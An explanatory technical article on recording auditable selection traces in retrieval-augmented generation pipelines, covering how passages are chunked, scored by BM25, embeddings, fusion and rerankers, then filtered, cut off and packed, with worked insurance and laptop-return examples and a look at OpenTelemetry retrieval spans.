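# Auditable context selection in language-model pipelines

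## How passages get into a model's context

A language model generates text from what it learned in training and the text it receives with each request. Training ends at some date, and the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it learned, stay fixed afterwards. They don't contain a company's contracts or yesterday's news. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives the model a few of them along with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes RAG as the default way to adapt a model to knowledge outside its parameters.

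A passage is a part of a document that the system stores and retrieves as a unit (engineers often say "chunk"). The context is all the text the model receives for one call, including instructions, earlier conversation and passages. A collection may hold millions of passages, but the model receives only a handful, so the choice of passages matters a great deal. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) calls the retrieval step "the primary decision-making component" of such a system. Context selection is auditable when the system records how it chose passages in a form that somebody else can check. This record is called a selection trace. For one request, it contains the candidates (every passage that some stage considered, whether or not the model received it), their scores, the settings in force and the resulting choices.

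In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) give the example of an insurance claims officer in India who asks an assistant whether a policy covers damage from a burst geyser, the local word for a water heater. The assistant searches policy wordings and claims files for the answer.

### Preparing the collection

Before the officer types anything, the system splits the documents into passages. It measures their length in tokens, the units in which a model processes text. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide for programmers, describes a search product that by default splits files into passages of 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words. Each passage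 shares 400 tokens with the next, so almost every sentence appears in two passages.

Splitting texts into pieces can destroy evidence. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) split short texts into pieces without overlap and discarded fragments of fewer than 20 tokens. With 80-token pieces, 23 of 500 test questions lost their answer before any search ran, compared with three for 140-token pieces. No retriever could have recovered those answers, and a trace that begins with the search would not show the loss.

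The system then builds an index, the structure that makes passages searchable. Word-based search scores a passage by the query words it contains. It takes little compute and is reliable for names, identifiers and clause numbers, but it misses passages that express the same idea in other words. Similarity search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from texts (384 numbers per text in Muthyam's experiments). That model is trained to produce similar lists for texts with related meanings.

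OpenAI illustrates the difference with the query "When did we go to the moon?" The sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" scores 0% on word overlap but 65% on embedding similarity. A sentence about eating a delicious moon cake scores 40% on word overlap and 28% on embedding similarity. These percentages only rank the sentences and don't measure the probability that a sentence answers the question. Because the two methods make different errors, many systems run both and merge the rankings, which Tang and colleagues consider a robust default.

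Comparing a query's embedding with every stored embedding would find the true nearest passages, but it takes too long in a large collection, so production systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only part of the collection. The most common design, HNSW, links embeddings into a graph, and the search follows the links towards the query, moving at each step to the nearest embedding it can reach (*RAG-Stack*, 2026). One setting controls how widely the search explores. A higher value finds more of the true neighbours but takes longer. Operators usually pick one value for all queries, and according to *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* (2025), this leaves no guarantee about how many true neighbours the search will find for any particular query.

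Missing some close passages may not matter much for the overall quality of answers. *ANN Search* (2026) compared thorough and sloppy searches on five benchmarks and found a negligible difference in the answers, presumably because the passages retrieved were nearly as close to the query as the ones missed. This average result is less reassuring to an auditor examining a single disputed answer, because a passage the search never reached has no score or rank, and the auditor can't tell from the list of candidates that it exists.

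The insurer will eventually revise its policy wording, so a file name doesn't reliably identify the words the file contained last March. The system can instead identify a passage by its hash, a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a text of any length. NIST's *hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, lists two properties of an approved hash function: nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, or two different inputs that produce the same one. If an auditor hashes an archived passage and gets the value in the record, the passage is for practical purposes certain to be identical to the one originally hashed. The log can therefore store the hash without the text, but somebody still has to keep the passage so that it can be read later.

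### From the question to the final prompt

Systems often rewrite a user's question before searching. OpenAI's product can turn a polite question about the height of the main office building into "primary office building height". Microsoft's *agentic retrieval overview* describes a service in which a language model reads the whole conversation and splits a compound question into subqueries, which run in parallel. Rewriting usually helps, but it can also change the question. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026), a study of where RAG pipelines go wrong, gives the example of a rewriter that adds a restriction the user never asked for, after which the retriever returns irrelevant passages.

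The system next applies access rules. The officer may see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. Darapaneni and colleagues describe three ways to enforce this. The system can store access attributes with every passage and filter on them at query time, keep a separate collection for each class of reader, or search everything and drop the forbidden passages before the model receives them. They rate the last method as the weakest because the store has already released the text by then. The choice also affects what a trace can contain. Forbidden passages never become candidates or receive scores if the system filters during the search. Filtering afterwards produces a scored list with some entries marked as removed, and that list is itself confidential.

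The retriever, the component that searches the index, returns a ranked list of candidates. OpenAI's product returns at most ten by default and fifty on request. Many systems then rescore the list with a reranker, a second and slower model. The retriever compares embeddings computed separately for the query and each passage, which is fast but crude, while a reranker typically processes the query and passage together. This adds considerable work. In a Microsoft cost estimate with three subqueries, fifty candidates per subquery and 500 tokens per candidate, the reranker processes 75,000 tokens for one question. A selection score is any number that a stage uses to rank or filter candidates. Scores from different stages are on different scales, and a passage can rank high at one stage and low at another.

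A cutoff then drops candidates below some rank or score, and a token budget caps what remains. Muthyam allowed about 452 tokens, enough for three full 140-token passages. When the retriever returned five passages, at least one came from the right source text for 83.4% of questions, but the answer was in the packed context for only 79.6%. The budget explains some of that gap. In other cases, the retriever probably found the right source but the wrong part of it.

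Builders keep token budgets small because tokens cost money and more text can make answers worse. In the same tests, a standard score for overlap with the reference answers peaked at 0.540 with three passages and fell to 0.426 with five. Muthyam used a small, older model with a 512-token limit, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

*Agentic Large Language Models* lists further steps that follow scoring, when the context is assembled. The system removes duplicates, makes sure that the passages cover different aspects of the query, prefers recent or specialised sources, and attaches details such as origin and date. If the passage with the second-highest score repeats the first, for example, the system may drop it and include the ninth instead.

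The system puts the resulting bundle, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls a "context package", into a template with the instructions, the earlier conversation and the officer's question. This produces the final prompt, the exact text that the system sends to the model after selection, truncation and formatting.

In the systems described so far, the designer fixes the order of the steps. In agentic systems, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, and it may search many times for one question. Each search has its own candidates and cutoff. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, point out that an error in the first search may show up only as a wrong answer two steps later, and that a later search may repair it. A trace for such a system has to cover the whole chain of searches.

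### Who audits a selection, and what they ask

The developer who built the pipeline wants to know which component to repair. The deployer, here the insurer that runs the assistant, must reconstruct a single request when a policyholder disputes the claim months later. The insurer needs to know which policy document the search returned, whether the exclusion clause was in the context, and which version of the instructions applied. As Darapaneni and colleagues observe, ordinary monitoring data would show that the request took 1.8 seconds and used 3,100 tokens, but not these details.

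A regulator is more likely to look across many requests, for instance to check that the system searched only the collections it may lawfully use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in operation, finds that Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer some logging of retrieved sources and citations. None of these logs is tamper-evident, so a later alteration might not show. This matters because the deployer often keeps the record that others will use to judge it.

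Courts need reliable evidence, and they can order a company to hand over what it has stored. Darapaneni and colleagues warn of a common mistake: a company logs every request in full for debugging, never deletes the logs, and learns during a lawsuit that it must produce them as evidence. The policyholder may never have used the assistant or known that it existed. Their questions are fairly narrow: whether the system used the current version of the right file, and whether the rule that decided the claim was in the model's context at all.

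These interests come down to three questions, which need different evidence. The first is what text the model received, which the final prompt shows. The second is why the system chose that text over the alternatives. To answer it, an auditor needs all the candidates, including the rejected ones, with their scores and the settings the system used to choose among them. The third is how much influence the text had, meaning the change in the model's output that a passage causes. Measuring influence requires changing or removing the passage and running the model again.

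A selection trace records which passages a model received and why, but not whether they influenced its answer. Naveed and colleagues describe an employee who asks a company chatbot what GDPR stands for and gets the correct answer. The retriever had not returned the section that defines the term. The model answered from its training, so it would be a mistake to attribute the answer to the retrieved passages.

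### What a log of questions and answers leaves out

Suppose the insurer had kept only questions and answers. Its log would contain the officer's question about the burst geyser and the assistant's wrong reply that the policy covers the damage. Darapaneni and colleagues describe two histories that fit this log equally well. In the first, the exclusion clause never reached the context, and the model answered faithfully from incomplete text. The splitting may have cut the clause in two, the ranking may have placed it too low, a circular in English may have displaced the relevant one in Telugu, or the access filter may have withheld it. In the second, the clause was in the context and the model contradicted it.

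An engineer fixes a search failure by working on the collection, the splitting or the ranking, and a model failure by changing the prompt or the model. The engineer can only guess from the log alone which failure occurred, but can tell from the final prompt by checking whether it contains the clause. If the clause is missing, the list of candidates helps locate the cause. If the clause ranked 14th and the cutoff was 10, the problem is probably in the ranking. If the clause isn't on the list at all, the problem is probably in an earlier step, such as the splitting, the filter, the query or the approximate search.

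Benchmarks that score only the final answer have the same blind spot, because, as Tang and colleagues note, they don't distinguish evidence that the model ignored from evidence that the retriever never found. Naveed and colleagues examined 1,500 runs of five open-source pipelines. Of the 357 runs that ended in a wrong answer, 71% had a fault in at least one stage before the model. A run can contain several faults, so the earlier fault did not necessarily cause the wrong answer, but "the model got it wrong" is still a poor first guess. Of all 1,500 runs, 37% contained a faulty stage, and more than a third of those still produced a correct answer, so a log of only questions and answers would have given nobody a reason to investigate them.

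## What to record at each scoring and selection step

Suppose a customer asks a retailer's assistant how long they have to return a faulty laptop. Six passages, A to F, become candidates. A and B state the current return period, and C comes from a policy the retailer has since replaced. The assistant runs a word search and an embedding search, merges the two rankings, keeps the top five passages, rescores them with a reranker and packs them into a budget of 1,300 tokens. The model receives B, A and C, so its context contains both the current return period and an outdated one.

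A simple log would list these three passages with their final scores, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.63, and a reader would naturally take them for the three best candidates. In fact E scored 0.64, slightly more than C, but was too long to fit. The full selection looks like this (the numbers are invented, but the methods are standard):

| Passage | BM25 rank | Embedding rank | Fused score | Reranker score | Tokens | Outcome |
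|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.03252 | 0.88 | 400 | Shown second |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0.03175 | 0.91 | 500 | Shown first |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0.03227 | 0.63 | 300 | Shown third |
| D | 4 | 6 | 0.03078 | 0.20 | 200 | Left out in packing: 100 tokens free |
| E | 5 | 3 | 0.03126 | 0.64 | 700 | Left out in packing: 400 tokens free |
| F | 6 | 5 | 0.03054 | none | – | Cut after fusion: sixth, limit five |

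### Word search and embedding search

The usual score for word search is BM25, which Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive from a statistical model of relevance. It is a sum with one term for each query word:

score = Σ w × f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg))

Here w is a weight that is larger for rarer words, f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and L_avg is the average length in the collection. The fraction rises with each occurrence but never reaches 1, so repeating "laptop" fifty times adds little to a passage's score. The setting k₁ controls how quickly the fraction levels off, and b controls how much the formula corrects for length. The theory doesn't determine either setting, but Robertson and Zaragoza report that values of k₁ between 1.2 and 2 and of b between 0.5 and 0.8 tended to work well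 in experiments, though the best values vary with the documents and queries.

Because BM25 is a sum, an auditor can split it by word and see, for instance, that a passage ranked high only because it contains "laptop". This requires each word's count and weight, the passage length, the average length and BM25's two settings. Some of these values depend on the whole collection. A word's weight, for example, depends on how many passages there are and how many contain the word, so adding a thousand product manuals changes the score of a returns policy even if its text stays the same.

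The name "BM25" doesn't identify the exact formula either. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Efficient Cloud Knowledge Base Search* (2026), which describes a system for telecom engineers, and *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025), which describes one for students, both compute each word's weight, w, from a logarithm and the constant 1. The first adds the constant after taking the logarithm, and the second adds it before. This difference can change which passage ranks higher. Suppose that in a collection of 10,000 passages, 100 contain "laptop", 1,200 contain "faulty" and 1,200 contain "return". Of two passages of average length, one contains only "laptop" and the other contains "faulty" and "return", each word once. With the constant inside the logarithm, the "laptop" passage ranks higher, scoring 4.60 against 4.24. With the constant outside, it ranks lower, scoring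 5.59 against 5.98. The trace therefore needs to include the version of the search software as well as the settings.

Embedding search usually ranks passages by cosine similarity. The program multiplies the query and passage vectors position by position, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The resulting score lies between −1 and 1. It can be split into one term per position, but the positions have no readable meaning, so the terms don't explain the score.

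Researchers have built methods to explain similarity scores after the fact. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, covers methods ranging from matching the tokens of the two texts to tracing the score back through the embedding model with derivatives. Such an explanation is a second calculation with its own assumptions, so a log that stores one should name the method. Small features of a text can also affect the score. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) looks for "sticky" tokens by inserting a single token into one sentence of a pair and measuring how much their similarity changes.

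For embedding search, the trace should contain the exact text that the system embedded (after any rewriting), the embedding model and its version, the similarity measure, the search settings, and each candidate's score and rank. If the trace also includes the query's embedding, an auditor can recompute its cosine similarity to the stored passage embeddings without rerunning the embedding model.

### Merging the two rankings

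BM25 scores have no fixed upper limit and cosines can't exceed 1, so adding them directly would make little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids this problem by using only the ranks. *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods* (Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher, 2009) defines a document's fused score as the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over all the rankings. Document A is first in one ranking and second in the other, so its fused score is 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.03252.

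Cormack and colleagues fixed the constant at 60 in a pilot test and found that the choice was "not critical". In that pilot, a standard measure of ranking quality was 0.2072 with a constant of 0, peaked at 0.2147 with a constant of 80 and fell to 0.2098 with a constant of 500. The best single system scored 0.2016. In the laptop example, any constant from 0 upwards gives the same order.

The depth of the lists can matter more. Suppose a passage gets no score from a list it is missing from. A passage that ranks first on one list and is missing from the other then scores 1/61, or 0.01639, which is less than a passage that ranks 61st on both. Whether the search returned 50 or 100 results can therefore decide which passage ranks higher. *Result Fusion*, a documentation page for the PyTerrier search library, gives defaults of 60 for the constant and 1,000 for the number of results. A trace should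 include such values even when nobody has changed them.

Fusion also discards the margins between scores. The fused scores are the same whether A scored far above B in the word search or only slightly above it. An auditor who wants to know the margin needs the original scores as well as the ranks.

Other systems keep the scores and rescale them. The telecom system in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Efficient Cloud Knowledge Base Search* maps the lowest score on each list to 0 and the highest to almost exactly 1, then adds the results with weights of 0.50 for embedding search, 0.35 for BM25 and 0.15 for a knowledge graph search. A passage's rescaled score therefore depends on the lowest and highest scores on its list. If three passages have cosines of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, the middle one gets 0.5. If the lowest cosine were 0.40 instead, the middle passage would get 0.75, though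 its text is the same. The trace needs to include the minimum and maximum of each list so that the rescaling can be undone.

### Rerankers

A reranker's score comes from a neural network and, like a cosine, doesn't split into readable parts. Many rerankers ask a language model a question such as "Does this passage answer the query?" and use the probability of "yes" as the score. Others use several grades instead of yes or no. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranked passages by their expected grade, which is the sum of each grade multiplied by its probability. With grades from 0 to 3, a passage that is certain to be a 2 has an expected grade of 2, and so does one with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for the four grades. The expected grade doesn't show this difference in certainty, so the trace should record all the probabilities.

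The record should also state how much of the passage the reranker processed. Zhuang and colleagues cut every text to its first 256 tokens. If the retailer's reranker had the same limit, E's score of 0.64 would be based on little more than a third of the passage.

Some rerankers score each passage alone, and others read all the candidates together. *System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer, 2026) tested the same models both ways on lists of 100 passages. On a 100-point measure of ranking quality, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.7 when it read passages singly and 38.7 when it read them together, while a 27-billion-parameter model scored 59.0 and 60.1. In the joint mode, a passage's score can depend on the other 99, so an auditor can't interpret it without the full list in its original order.

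### Why a score of 0.91 isn't a 91% chance

A has a fused score of 0.03252 and a reranker score of 0.88. The fused score is close to the maximum for two lists, which is 2/61 or about 0.033, so the higher reranker score doesn't mean that A did better in reranking than in fusion. Scores from two embedding models can also be on different scales. *ReGround* (2026), which links peer reviewers' comments to the evidence they concern, reports an average cosine of 0.377 between a comment and its own evidence under one common model. A cutoff of 0.5 would probably discard most of these correct pairs. If an operator replaces the embedding model and keeps the old cutoff, the cutoff no longer marks the same degree of similarity.

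The reranker's scores look like probabilities, but ranking doesn't require them to be calibrated, and the usual methods don't calibrate them. If they were calibrated, about 90% of the passages scored around 0.9 would be relevant. BM25 is derived from the probability of relevance, but the derivation drops every factor that is the same for all passages, because such factors don't affect the order. Robertson and Zaragoza note that some of these factors would be very hard to estimate, so it isn't easy to recover a probability from the score. For neural rerankers, Dinzinger and colleagues point out that common training methods depend only on the differences between the scores of passages for the same query. Adding 5 to all of those scores wouldn't affect training, so training doesn't fix their absolute level.

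Zhuang and colleagues tested seven rerankers against human judgments, and none was calibrated. One was Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 whose vendor promises calibrated probabilities. Only 66% of the passages that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant, compared with 42% for MiniLM, an older and much smaller reranker.

The wording of the question put to the reranker also affects its scores. When Dinzinger and colleagues asked whether a passage answers the query, Jev's probabilities were off by 0.075 on average. The average error tripled to 0.224 when they asked instead whether the passage is relevant, meaning that it "answers the query or contains information that directly addresses it", though the ranking hardly changed. A trace that names the reranker but omits its prompt therefore leaves out something that can change every score.

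Operators can correct the scores with a formula fitted to human judgments. Zhuang and colleagues fitted one with two parameters on 2,257 judged pairs, and it reduced Jev's mean squared error on a later test set from 0.213 to 0.147. Averaged over four collections from other fields, the same correction raised the error slightly, from 0.197 to 0.214. The retailer would have to fit its own correction and log the raw score, the corrected score and the parameters.

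Even a perfect correction would give only the probability that a human judge would label the passage relevant. C discusses exactly what the customer asked about, so a judge who didn't know that the retailer had replaced the policy would reasonably call it relevant.

### Filters and cutoffs

To keep C out, the retailer needs a filter, which is a yes-or-no rule based on facts about a passage instead of a score. A rule that drops expired policies would have removed C, and the packing step would then have chosen B, A and D, but this rule needs dates. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language-model systems, can check whether the retrieved documents were current on the date of the decision, but it needs an identified snapshot of the collection as well as the trace. The toolkit returns an explicit "unknown" when the inputs don't settle a check, and it would be sensible for the trace to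 do the same so that a missing date isn't mistaken for a valid one.

For each filter, the trace should contain the rule, its version, and the candidates before and after filtering. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which proposes a filter for risky web pages, recommends reporting how many candidates were available before each filter action. If the model stops receiving a page, either the filter has become stricter or the search has stopped finding the page, and only the list of candidates before filtering shows which happened.

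The most informative number to record for a cutoff is the margin, the gap between the last candidate kept and the first one dropped. After fusion, D had 0.03078 and F had 0.03054, a margin of 0.00024. Fused scores are always close together, so the ranks are a better guide to how close the decision was. D came fourth and sixth, while F came sixth and fifth. If the embedding search had put F fourth, the two would have tied, and the outcome would have depended on a tie-breaking rule.

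Ties are common with rerankers that round their scores and with rank fusion, where a document ranked fourth and sixth gets the same sum as one ranked sixth and fourth. Jev returns scores with two decimals, which left many documents tied in tests by Zhuang and colleagues. When they gave Jev three grades of relevance instead of two, its ranking quality fell by 0.008 if ties stayed in BM25 order and rose by 0.011 if ties were broken randomly. The tie-breaking rule, which programmers rarely think of as a setting, determined whether the extra grade seemed to help or hurt.

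Some systems choose a different cutoff for each query. The rule in *Beyond Ranking* looks for the depth that best balances two aims: most of the passages returned should be relevant, and most of the relevant passages should be returned. For each depth k, it computes

2 × (sum of the first k probabilities) / (k + sum of all the probabilities)

and picks the depth with the highest value. If the laptop scores were calibrated, the values for one to five passages would be 0.43, 0.68, 0.78, 0.84 and 0.79, so the rule would keep B, A, E and C and drop D. With Jev's corrected scores, Zhuang and colleagues found that this rule did much better than always keeping ten passages (0.638 against 0.506 on the measure it tries to maximise). For an auditor, though, it has a cost. The cutoff now depends on every candidate's score, including the rejected ones, so nobody can check it from the passages shown.

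### Choosing passages one after another

A and B both state the current return period, so the second adds little to the first. Maximal marginal relevance is a common way to avoid such repetition. It picks passages one at a time, and at each step it gives every remaining candidate the value

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to a passage already chosen

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The retailer's assistant doesn't use this method, but suppose it did, with λ at 0.7. B goes first. If A's similarity to B is 0.90 and E's is 0.30, A is now worth 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.346, and E is worth 0.7 × 0.64 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.358. E narrowly wins the second place. Together B and E take up 1,200 tokens, no other passage fits, and the outdated policy stays out.

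Under this method, a passage has no single score because its value changes with every choice. *Decoupled Learning and Selection in Slate Recommendation for Privacy and Stability* (Urmian, Liu and Khalil, 2026) lists what a log must contain for someone to replay this kind of selection: the candidates, their scores, the similarities the program looked up, the settings, the final list and the tie-breaking rule. The paper is about recommendation, but the steps are the same. The program already has all of this information, so logging it takes storage but little extra computation.

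Budget packing is also a sequence of choices. The assistant takes the passages in order of their reranker scores and adds each one that fits. B and A use 900 of the 1,300 tokens. E needs 700 and only 400 are left, so the assistant skips E and adds C. That leaves 100 tokens, so it also skips D, which needs 200.

Several details of this procedure affected the answer. If the program had stopped at the first passage that didn't fit, the model would have received only B and A, and would not have told the customer about the old policy. With a budget of 1,600 tokens, E would have fitted instead of C. The trace must therefore include the budget, the length of each passage, the program that counted the tokens and the rule for passages that don't fit.

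Urmian and colleagues also show how to use margins in a sequence of this kind. At each step, the auditor records how far the winner was ahead of the best remaining rival. If every candidate's value changes by less than half the smallest margin, the program makes the same choices in the same order. In the packing step, B beat A by 0.03, A beat E by 0.24, and C beat D by 0.43 (E was no longer a rival because it didn't fit). Half of the smallest margin is 0.015. A larger change could swap A and B, but the program still selects the same three passages as long as no score moves by 0.12 or more. The gap of 0.01 between E and C is the smallest in the table, but it has no effect because E is too long in either order.

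### The minimal record

The laptop example shows fairly well what a trace can't do without. For each candidate, including the rejected ones, it needs:

- an identifier and a hash of the text
- the rank and raw score at every stage that the candidate reached
- its length in tokens
- if it was rejected, the stage and the reason, in a form that a program can check ("700 tokens needed, 400 free")

For the request as a whole, it needs:

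- the original question and every rewritten query
- the index snapshot and the versions of the search software, embedding model, reranker and prompts
- all settings, including defaults
- the filter rules, cutoffs, budget, tie-breaking rules and the margin at each choice

An auditor can calculate the margins from the scores if the log keeps enough decimals, but storing the margins makes it easy to search thousands of requests for close decisions.

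Some evidence suggests that rejected candidates are worth recording. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, built a prototype that chooses which service should carry out a request and records the rules applied, the alternatives rejected and the reasons. All six of Chernov's audit questions could be answered from these records, but only two from a conventional log of what the system had admitted or refused. Chernov wrote the questions, some of which concern the alternatives, so the result isn't surprising, and the tests covered rule-based filtering but not ranking. Still, the comparison shows that later analysis can't recover an alternative that was never logged. *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026), a study of programs written by language models, similarly recommends storing the reason for rejection with the candidate and keeping failures and unknown results as separate categories.

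Existing tools cover part of this list. ragwise's *Observability*, the documentation of an open-source retrieval library, describes an always-on trace of every passage considered, with its BM25, embedding and fused scores. The listed fields include no reranker score, reason for exclusion or index version. An auditor could work out which passages the library dropped, but not why. The sample output shows a reciprocal rank fusion score of 0.93. With two lists and the usual constant, such a score can't exceed 0.033, so the library must have rescaled it or calculated it differently. The trace doesn't give the formula.

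Early stages deserve as much attention as late ones. Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, study how much a prompt's test score overstates its performance when developers used the same test to choose the prompt. They show that when the data determine a first-stage shortlist, making that shortlist is already part of the selection rather than "free preprocessing", and their accounting requires a log of the shortlisting rule. The retailer's reranker chose among just five passages, after the searches had excluded the rest of the collection.

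Their accounting doesn't require logging formatting, truncation or the removal of duplicates, since these steps add no statistical bias when they come after selection. A selection trace has a different purpose and does need to record them, because cutting the last sentence from B, for example, could remove the return period itself.

Even a complete record covers only the passages that became candidates. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves that labels on the selected items alone can't establish how much relevant material a search missed. To estimate that, an auditor has to sample the rest of the collection and judge the sampled passages for relevance, which requires a saved snapshot of the collection.

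### When a language model selects

A language model can select passages in several ways, which leave very different records. If the program reads the model's probability of "yes" for each passage, the result is an ordinary reranker score with margins and cutoffs. If the program instead asks the model to write down a grade, much of that information is lost. When Zhuang and colleagues had an older model, FLAN-UL2, grade 5,000 pairs of queries and passages, it gave 4,793 of them the lowest grade, so the tie-breaking rule determined almost the whole ranking. Across eight collections, the average ranking quality was between 0.44 and 0.48 when ties stayed in BM25 order, and between 0.20 and 0.36 when they were ordered randomly.

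A model can also read all the candidates and write out a ranking. This produces no scores, so nobody can tell from the list whether third place was a close decision. The trace should contain the full prompt with the candidates in the order the model read them, the raw output, the model version and the sampling settings. It should also record what the program did if the model left out a passage or listed one twice.

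A searching agent has even more freedom, because it also chooses the queries and decides when to stop. The system can log each query, the results with their scores, the passages the agent opened, the text that stayed in its context and when it stopped. This log covers each search but not the queries the agent could have made and didn't. If the agent searched for "laptop warranty" but never for "faulty goods returns", the log would contain only the first query. The decision to stop after three searches also has no score margin that an auditor could check.

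Asking the model for its reasons doesn't reliably fill these gaps. Suppose the model writes that it chose B "because it is the most recent policy". It generated this sentence in the same way as any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, and nothing in that process checks the sentence against the computation that led to B. If the model wrote the reason after naming B, the reason can't have caused the choice. If it wrote the reason first, the reason may well have influenced the choice, but unmentioned factors, such as B's place at the top of the list, could have mattered too.

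The model's stated reason may be true and is often a useful hint. The trace should store it as model output, record whether it came before or after the choice, and keep it separate from reasons like "700 tokens needed, 400 free", which follow from a rule anyone can reapply. To test the model's reason, an investigator could change only the date in B and rerun the selection several times. If the model keeps choosing B, the date probably wasn't decisive.

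### Scoring passages by their effect on the next action

All the scores so far measure how well a passage matches the question, but an agent that takes actions may need something else. For instance, a coding agent could receive ten files that resemble the bug report but not the one failing test that would change its next edit. *Decision-Aware Memory Cards* (Guan, Zhao and Deng, 2026) therefore ranks pieces of context by their expected effect on what the agent does next.

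A language model acts as judge. For each candidate, it writes down what the agent would do without the passage and what it would do with it. It then estimates four quantities between 0 and 1: how much the action changes, how far success depends on the passage, how much the expected outcome improves, and the risk that the passage misleads the agent. It adds a short reason and its own confidence. A program combines the estimates:

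score = 0.34 × action change + 0.26 × necessity + 0.28 × improvement − 0.22 × risk − 0.08 × cost

The cost is the passage's length in tokens divided by 1,000, plus a fifth of the risk, with a maximum of 1. The formula doesn't use the reason or the confidence.

The method could separate A from C in the laptop question. If the judge gives A 0.8 for action change, 0.6 for necessity, 0.7 for improvement and 0.1 for risk, A scores 0.57. C would change the assistant's reply just as much, but for the worse. The separation depends on the judge recognising C as the old policy. A judge that does might give C 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, for a score of 0.09. In stress tests with harmful context, the method selected outdated items in about 70% of cases, though it always ranked the correct item above them.

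An auditor can check the arithmetic, which is more than most rerankers allow, but the inputs are a model's guesses. The agent doesn't act once with the passage and once without it to measure the difference. Guan and colleagues say that their scores aren't measured causal effects and that they set the weights by hand. The choice of judge also matters a good deal. When they trained a smaller model to imitate the judgments of Claude Opus 4.7, its top-five lists overlapped with the original's by only 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

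The best result comes from a test on 50 real software problems, where the task was to find the file that needed changing. BM25 put a correct file first in 58% of cases, and reranking its top 50 with a Qwen model as judge raised this to 78%. The share of correct files in the top ten stayed at about 71%, so the method improved the order more than the coverage. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from asking about actions, because the comparison didn't include the same model asked only about relevance. The test also didn't measure whether an agent fixed more bugs.

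On artificial tasks, removing the top-scored item reduced a measure of context quality from 0.245 to zero, while removing a random item reduced it only to 0.205. The measure compares the selected items with a list of correct ones, so this result shows that the top-scored item was usually the correct one, but not that an agent behaved differently without it. On the harder of two artificial test sets, ordinary retrieval selected better context than the new method (0.525 against 0.425).

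The method then rewrites the selected items as "memory cards", short notes on when to consult the item, what evidence it contains, what action it suggests, what could go wrong without it and where it applies. In one check, the cards were about half as long as the originals. The timing of this step can change the selection. If the retailer's assistant halved every passage after packing, the model would still receive B, A and C, in 600 tokens. If it halved them before packing, A, B, C, D and E would need only 1,050 tokens and all five would fit. The trace has to record when the compression took place. It also has to include a hash of each card and its source passage, because the model reads only the card.

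## Trace formats, legal duties and retention

A company that wants to keep such a record will probably look first at the traces its software already produces, which engineers use to find slow or broken steps. To engineers, a trace covers everything the software did for one request and consists of spans. Each span records one operation's name, its start and end times, whether it failed, which larger operation it belongs to, and its attributes, which are named values such as a model name or a token count.

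For the laptop question, one outer span would cover the whole request, with spans inside it for the two searches, the reranking and the call to the language model. An ordinary trace might show that a search took 80 milliseconds. The trace becomes a selection trace only if somebody adds the candidates, scores and settings.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a widely used format for traces. It also publishes semantic conventions, which are lists of standard attribute names that let one company's tools read another's spans. The convention for retrieval is fairly new and was added in version 1.40, according to a version history by the database company Greptime (2026).

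### The OpenTelemetry retrieval span

The April 2026 text of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists ten attributes for a retrieval span. A program must always record the name of the operation, "retrieval". It must record five more when they apply: the type of error if the search failed, an identifier for the data source, the provider, the model and the server's port. Two others are recommended, the server's address and a number called top_k. The last two, the returned documents and the text of the query, are left out unless somebody switches them on. A span can therefore comply with the convention without containing the query or the returned documents.

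Several of these attributes are less informative than they look. The data source identifier names a collection but not its version, so it stays the same when the retailer replaces its returns policy. The convention has one attribute for the model, although the laptop search used both an embedding model and a reranker. It describes top_k as a "sampling setting", and in text generation top_k limits the tokens a model may choose from. Programmers will probably use it here for the number of documents requested, but an auditor who finds a 5 there has to ask what it means.

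Each returned document should have at least an identifier and a relevance score. The description doesn't specify which stage the score comes from, what scale it is on or how to order the documents. The same text does require a program to list messages to the language model in the order it sent them.

Suppose the retailer records the whole selection in one retrieval span and turns on both optional attributes. The span then contains the customer's question and the simple list of B, A and C, which makes C look like the third-best candidate. The retailer could instead create a separate span for each search, which would capture all six passages with their BM25 scores and cosines. If the lists are in rank order, an auditor could repeat the fusion and see that F dropped out.

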